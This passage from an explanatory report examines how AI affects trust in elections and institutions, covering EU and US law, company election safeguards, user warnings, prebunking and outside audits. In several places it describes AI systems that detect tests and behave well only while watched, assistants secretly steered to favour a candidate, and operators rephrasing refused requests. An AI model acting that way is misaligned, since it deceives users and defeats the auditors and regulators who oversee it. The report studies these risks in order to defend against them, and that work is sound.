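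The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news sources by 0.05, a very small amount (Campante and colleagues reported 0.1 in an earlier version). Trust fell in the newspaper itself and in public broadcasters, as well as in TikTok and X. Yet these readers visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

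Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less but relied on it more. The researchers suggest that readers came to doubt every source but lost more trust in the alternatives, which made a careful newspaper relatively more valuable to them. This is encouraging, but 94% of quiz takers were already subscribers, and people who have never had a newspaper they trust may have no such source to turn to. A follow-up survey a year later, with a different sample, found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

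These studies are about news and video, so they don't show whether AI fakes, or talk about them, make people doubt that an election was fair.

### Too much trust or too little

The students who followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times running trusted it too much, while the Canadians who called more news false after learning about AI trusted the true stories too little. Advice that reduces one of these errors can increase the other. If a government tells people to be suspicious of whatever they see on a screen, they may resist a steered assistant more often, but they may also dismiss a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe.

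Both problems can affect the same person. A voter who decides that newspapers and broadcasters are all unreliable still needs information and may ask an assistant for it. Whoever controls the assistant could then mislead her more easily, because she no longer compares its answers with anything else. No study described here has measured how many people respond this way, and the German newspaper's readers did the opposite.

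A general warning cannot calibrate trust because it doesn't identify which sources are reliable. Students in the chatbot experiments benefited from feedback on the particular chatbot they were using. The German quiz gave readers feedback on their own ability to recognise fakes, which may be why they returned to a source that checks pictures for them.

### Careless institutions

Simon thinks institutions may do more harm to public trust by using AI carelessly than manipulators do on purpose. People in many countries already dislike governments, parties and news organisations using AI, and expect it to make these institutions worse. If citizens believe that politicians are using AI to interfere with elections, they could trust elections less, even if such interference is very rare.

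Suppose a city lets a chatbot answer letters about housing benefit, and the chatbot gets some of the rules wrong. Nobody has tried to deceive the tenants, but a tenant who loses money because of a wrong answer may conclude that the city does not care whether its letters are true. She may not believe the next letter, even if a person wrote it carefully.

Simon's argument is a plausible forecast, but he presents no measurements comparing the two kinds of harm. A survey in which people expect AI to make government worse is not evidence that it has. The argument's main strength is that carelessness does not require a conspiracy and can occur wherever officials use AI.

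AI could also give people better reasons to trust institutions. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it could help officials use data, tell citizens accurately what they are entitled to and gather the views of far more people than can attend a public meeting. This might help voters who feel that politicians ignore them. In one experiment the paper describes, an AI suggested more courteous wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time, and their conversations improved. In another, an AI wrote statements meant to win wide agreement within a group, and participants preferred them to statements written by people.

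*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook with many more proposals. One chapter is about how AI could turn people's everyday experiences into clear arguments for a public debate. Such debate tends to favour those who already know the right vocabulary.

So far, the evidence that AI can improve discussions is stronger than the evidence that governments act on them. Citizens would also have to trust the system that summarises what they said. If a council uses an AI to reduce 10,000 residents' comments to two pages, whoever controls that AI can drop an objection as easily as Helen's ministry dropped the inconvenient studies. Each resident knows only what she wrote.

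## What do laws, company rules and tested defences achieve?

Some defences against abused trust work, but few restrain whoever controls an AI assistant. In two experiments, a chatbot moved people's political views about half as far when they were given a short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade. European and American laws on AI deception deal mostly with impostors, or with harm to people's health and money. A company that secretly biased its assistant towards one candidate might break none of these laws, and its own rules could not stop it.

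### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Somebody sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
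3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must make people much less able to reach an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate, so the ban can cover a chatbot that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. The Commission does not share the reading in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which criticises the act for prohibiting only intentional manipulation. The paper's stronger criticism is that the ban can miss answers that are accurate but misleading.

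If Mia Taylor lived in the EU and the owner of her assistant had told it to favour one candidate for mayor, the case would meet the first condition and probably the second. The third would be harder to meet, because the Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour. A regulator could hardly call the tiny shift in the eight-week basic income experiment substantial, but a slanted answer to a direct question about a ballot might have more effect.

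The case would most likely fail on the fourth condition, significant harm. The Commission understands this as serious damage to people's physical or psychological health, or to their financial or economic interests. A voter who picks a different mayor has not been injured or lost money. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly says that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

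A lawyer could still argue the opposite. The Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with broader harm to society, and it considers how many people a practice affects. But it wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, and its guidelines offer little help with elections. The European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices under the AI Act* that the guidelines contain no concrete election examples.

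One example of a deceptive technique in the Commission's guidelines comes close to a hidden loyalty. It is a system that learns to recognise when someone is testing it and behaves well only until the test ends. A regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

### An election rule that depends on intent

Another part of the AI Act deals directly with elections and does not require proof of harm. It classes AI systems "intended to be used" to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk, so companies must assess the systems' risks before selling them. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* examines the Commission's draft guidelines on this rule. The guidelines cover chatbots that campaign for a candidate and tools that match voters with parties, whoever runs them.

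General-purpose assistants fall outside the rule if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about parties and procedures. An assistant without such safeguards could count as a voting adviser. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes this distinction, but thinks the Commission should state it more clearly and specify which safeguards are sufficient.

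On paper, this rule fits better than the ban on manipulation when an owner tilts an assistant, because the owner intends to influence votes and voters see its output. In practice, the owner would describe the product as a general assistant with good safeguards, and a regulator would need the hidden instruction, or testimony about it, to prove otherwise. The rule is therefore most useful against people who admit that their product is meant to influence votes.

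These high-risk rules also do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

### Labels for AI and for political advertising

The AI Act's disclosure duties began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), companies must design AI systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to what the systems generate. Those who use AI must disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026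 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

These duties target impostors. A chatbot that posed as a county election clerk would break them, as would an unlabelled imitation of a president's voice. Someone running an AI swarm to deceive voters is unlikely to label its posts, but the duties give regulators a simple offence to prosecute if they find the operator. The text rule also has a large exception. A publisher does not have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it.

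A duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to stop a controller from steering an assistant, because users of ChatGPT or Grok already know that it is an AI. They would need to know whose interests it serves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) notes that biased outputs do not seem to meet the existing legal thresholds for disinformation, which has to be false or misleading, or for a violation of human rights.

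Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned. Advertisers need people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

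A party that paid an AI company for favourable mentions would probably be buying political advertising, so users would have to see a label. A company that favoured a party for its own reasons would be a harder case. The regulation also gives limited protection against planted material, because a sponsored article can lose its label when an assistant summarises it.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes the danger most accurately. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that the makers of the most advanced models should assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Its definition of manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, both in large populations and in a few people who make important decisions, so it includes voters and ministers. A company that signs the code promises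 to test for the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report to the Commission's AI Office.

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026. Its weakness is that a company mostly assesses its own model. That may work well against danger from users or outsiders, but it works badly when the danger comes from the company's own leaders.

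### American rules and the courts

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so callers generally need people's consent before using one. The ruling came too late for Steve Kramer's case. He was fined for the false caller ID, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. The ruling has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that judges hearing private lawsuits under the 1991 law do not have to accept the commission's interpretation.

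By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Most require a label, and some ban deceptive fakes for a period before an election. California passed two of the strictest, and a federal judge struck down both in August 2025. One restricted the distribution of deceptive election material, and the judge found that it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. A main challenger was Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice. The other law required large platforms to block such material, which conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. X, Elon Musk's social network, has also sued Minnesota over its deepfake law.

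These cases suggest that if a law banned tilting an assistant's political answers, the owner could argue in an American court that the tilt expresses an opinion, as a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate does. A law that only required the owner to disclose the tilt would probably have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

A federal rule on political slant in AI already exists, but it covers only what the government buys. President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can easily see them. This is a sensible standard for officials' assistants because it forbids slant only when it is hidden. A supplier can help show compliance by disclosing its system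 prompt or test results.

However, the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to exclude. The administration therefore helps to decide what counts as neutral. Because companies that want federal contracts have a reason to agree, the administration could use the order to exert the kind of hidden political influence that the order is supposed to prevent.

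Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws in general. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep laws he considers too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

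### What the companies promise

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies will manage the dangers of more capable models. The leading companies disagreed about whether these frameworks should cover manipulation.

| Company | Was manipulation a separate risk in its 2025 safety framework? | Did it sign the safety chapter of the EU code? |
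|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, from September | Yes |
| OpenAI | No, dropped in April | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and said it would deal with it through its rules for users, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Three months later, it agreed to sign an EU code that names harmful manipulation as a major risk. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

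A company can test for political misuse without mentioning it in a framework, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April, gives results for two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **Neutrality.** Opus scored 95% and Sonnet 96% for treating prompts from across the political spectrum with equal depth. A model would lose marks for writing a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other.
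- **Election misuse.** Anthropic gave the models 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Opus responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 99.8% of the time.
- **Influence operations.** In simulated conversations that followed a manipulator's tactics step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

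The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because an operator can rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting help, an operator who made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of getting help at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic also uses automated monitoring and a team of investigators to find coordinated abuse.

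The company also tested whether its newest models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, they refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview completed more than half. Anthropic judges that both would still need substantial human direction. The result is especially relevant to open models, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

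AI companies' election rules are hard to compare because they cover different things. Google has made Gemini decline many election questions, which prevents some errors but withholds useful answers. Meta's main rule requires political advertisers to disclose realistic images, video or audio made with AI. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which treats drafting campaign material as a legitimate use.

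Anthropic once ran its neutrality test on its rivals' models, in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Grok scored this high even though xAI had repeatedly rewritten its political instructions a few months earlier. A model can evidently treat both sides' requests with equal care even if its owner adjusts its opinions.

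These rules can stop a user from running fake accounts or an employee from changing a prompt without approval, but none of them restrains the company's leaders, who write the rules, choose the tests and can order exceptions. The monitoring team also works for the leaders, so it can't be relied on to stop them if they decide to favour a candidate.

### A warning before the conversation

Users can also learn to be more careful. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed randomly chosen Americans a warning of about 50 words. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone in the study then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change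 their mind.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of those who saw the warning also learned which side the chatbot would take. The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Warning | Reduction in attitude change |
|---|---|
| General warning, housing | 1.8 points |
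| General warning, 15 questions | 3.2 points (p = 0.053) |
| General warning plus the chatbot's side, 15 questions | 3.5 points (p = 0.046) |

Orchinik and Rand pooled the two experiments and estimated that warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The reduction in points was modest, because the chatbots did not change people's attitudes much even without warnings.

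The true reduction in persuasion may be somewhat larger than 48%. The chatbot nearly always argued against the person's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Some of the change in the unwarned group was probably this drift, which no warning would prevent. On the other hand, the warning may have hinted at what the researchers expected and led some participants to report less change.

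Telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. A reminder that it might be biased at all seems to provide most of the benefit. This is encouraging for defending against hidden agendas, since nobody can tell users which way a secretly steered assistant is biased. Unlike the disclaimer on the writing assistants, the warning worked, perhaps because the warning mentioned motives as well as mistakes.

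Warnings about deepfakes had made people doubt real videos, so this warning could have had a similar side effect. Participants' trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be chance. But every warned participant then talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned users also discount good answers from an honest assistant, which they say future research should examine. They also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether a warning still works a week later or after someone has seen it fifty times.

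Somebody must also deliver the warning, and a company that is steering its users has little reason to. Schools, libraries and election offices could do it, but EU law will not require them to. The AI Act's literacy duty concerns the staff of organisations that make or use AI. The European Union softened that duty in July 2026, so employers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

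### Answering election rumours in advance

Another kind of warning, called "prebunking", refutes a particular rumour before people meet it at full strength, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether AI could do this in the last days of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

The experiment involved 5,432 registered voters and used material written by GPT-4o. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. The prebunking dealt with claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that electoral rolls were full of dead or impossibly old people. A control group discussed or read about another voting subject. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours, and rated how far they agreed with them from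 0 to 10.

The control group's belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points after they read the articles, while the prebunked group's fell by about 0.13. The difference of 0.32 points is small, but 0.20 points remained when the researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again after the election. Prebunking also reduced belief in the rumours it had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later, which suggests that people learned something about election rumours in general.

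The prebunking immediately raised trust in the national vote count by 0.16 points, with the largest gain among Republicans, who had started with the least trust. After the election, the difference had shrunk to 0.08 points, which could have been chance. People's trust in elections evidently depends heavily on whether their side wins. After Donald Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence in the election rose by about one point relative to other voters', roughly six times the immediate effect of the prebunking.

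Linegar and colleagues found no clear advantage for the chatbot over the article in reducing belief in the rumours, but the article group had only 624 people, so they could have missed a small advantage. If the two work about equally well, an election office would do better to publish articles, because they are cheaper and reporters and rival parties can read them.

Prebunking could help against false stories that outsiders plant for assistants to repeat or that swarms spread, but only if officials can predict the stories. Rumours about non-citizens and dead voters are easy to predict because they return at every American election, but an invented scandal about a council candidate is not. Prebunking is also a form of persuasion, and a government could use it to discredit a true report of fraud.

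### Checking the assistant from outside

Nobody has tested the remaining defences on voters or officials the way researchers have tested warnings. The case for these defences is based on how each kind of abuse works.

The most promising defence against a controller is an independent audit that repeatedly puts the same questions to an assistant over months. Repeated tests can show the day the answers changed, so the auditor can ask what the company did that day, whereas a single test shows a tilt but not its source. If an assistant favours one candidate in 50% of its answers one week and 60% the next, about 390 answers from each week give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would require about 9,800 answers from each week, which software can collect.

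Audits have three main weaknesses. A new version of a model may answer differently for innocent reasons, so a sudden change does not prove intent. The auditor has to imitate real users, including what an assistant remembers about them. A model could also detect the test, or act on its loyalty only with a few users whom the auditor never thinks to imitate.

More access would help with all of these. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) points out that companies' decisions about what chatbots may say are closed to outside researchers, who have to infer them from the chatbots' answers. The experiments on hidden loyalties suggest that an auditor with the right to see training data and a log of every change to the system prompt could do much better.

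Publishing system prompts is an easier step. If the published text is complete, anyone can see whether the assistant has a standing instruction to favour a candidate. xAI's published prompt was not enough to explain why Grok consulted Musk's views. An inspector could check, without notice, that the assistant is running the published prompt and nothing else. This would catch a hidden instruction, but not a leaning the company had trained into the model.

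A duty of loyalty would let a regulator act against an AI service that secretly serves someone other than its users, without having to prove that the users were harmed. Doctors and lawyers must act in the interests of their patients and clients, and a lawyer who secretly works for the other side is in the wrong even if the client loses nothing. Bruce Schneier has argued for a similar duty on organisations that hold people's data and run AI services for them. It would cover the biased ballot advice that the AI Act's harm test seems to miss.

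The duty is difficult to apply to politics, though, because an assistant's owner can't judge what serves a voter in an election the way a lawyer can judge what wins a client's case. A workable version would probably be narrower, requiring companies to disclose any political aim or payment and to follow the user's stated values when she asks for help with a choice. It would also need an enforcer that the government of the day could not direct, since officials could otherwise treat unwelcome answers as breaches of the duty.

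### Proof of origin and proof of personhood

Labels on AI-made material depend on the honesty of whoever makes it. Proof of origin instead helps makers of genuine material show where it came from. A camera or editing program attaches a signed digital record to a file, showing which device made it, when, and any later changes. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A broadcaster could use this to show that a news bulletin announcing a candidate's withdrawal did not come from its studio.

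This would also weaken the liar's dividend, since a politician could less easily dismiss a signed recording as a deepfake. But uploading a file or taking a screenshot often removes the record, so its absence proves nothing. If the public came to expect signatures, a politician could cast doubt on a recording that a whistleblower made secretly on an old phone by pointing out that it had no signature. A signature may also identify whoever made the recording, which could endanger a source.

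Proof of origin does little against an AI swarm because the swarm posts mostly text. Proof of personhood is meant to counter such swarms. A person shows an issuer once that she is human and does not already have a credential. She can then use the credential to prove this to a website without revealing her name. The website limits her to one account, or a few, so an operator who wants a thousand accounts posing as neighbours needs many real people.

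The same system could help an agency that receives 20,000 comments check whether 20,000 different people sent them. It would not show whether those people wrote the comments themselves or formed their opinions independently. Operators could also rent credentials from people who need the money, or recruit real supporters, as happened in Ethiopia.

How much privacy people lose depends on how the system is designed. A well-designed system prevents the issuer from seeing where people use their credentials, and prevents websites from linking one person's accounts. Without these protections, the system would give a government a list of who says what. A dissident might be safer on a forum full of bots than on one that requires a credential from the state. Some schemes scan people's irises to make sure that nobody registers twice, and many people reasonably object to this. Others rely on official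 documents and would exclude people who have none.

Officials who receive a strange call or message from a colleague can call back on a number they already have. This old method is better than either technology. It defeats even a perfect imitation of a voice, unless the impostor has also taken over the colleague's phone.

### Records of officials' conversations

Officials' private use of assistants is easier to fix than most of these problems, because governments can set rules for their own staff. Those rules could require a record of the official's question, the full answer, the date and the exact model version. An investigator could then put the same question to several assistants and see whether the original answer was unusual.

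The record needs to cover ministers' personal accounts as well as government software, or it would leave out chats like those that German ministries seem to treat as private. The contract also has to require the supplier to keep its system prompts and hand them over to a court.

Recording makes it possible to find out later that someone steered an assistant, which may discourage a supplier that wants to keep its contract, but it doesn't prevent the steering. It also creates a problem for ministers, who need to be able to test bad ideas in private. A minister who expects to read the conversation in a newspaper may stop asking or switch to an unrecorded phone. Governments could reduce this problem by keeping the records closed to the public for some years, while giving immediate access to auditors and to any court that hears an appeal like Helen's.
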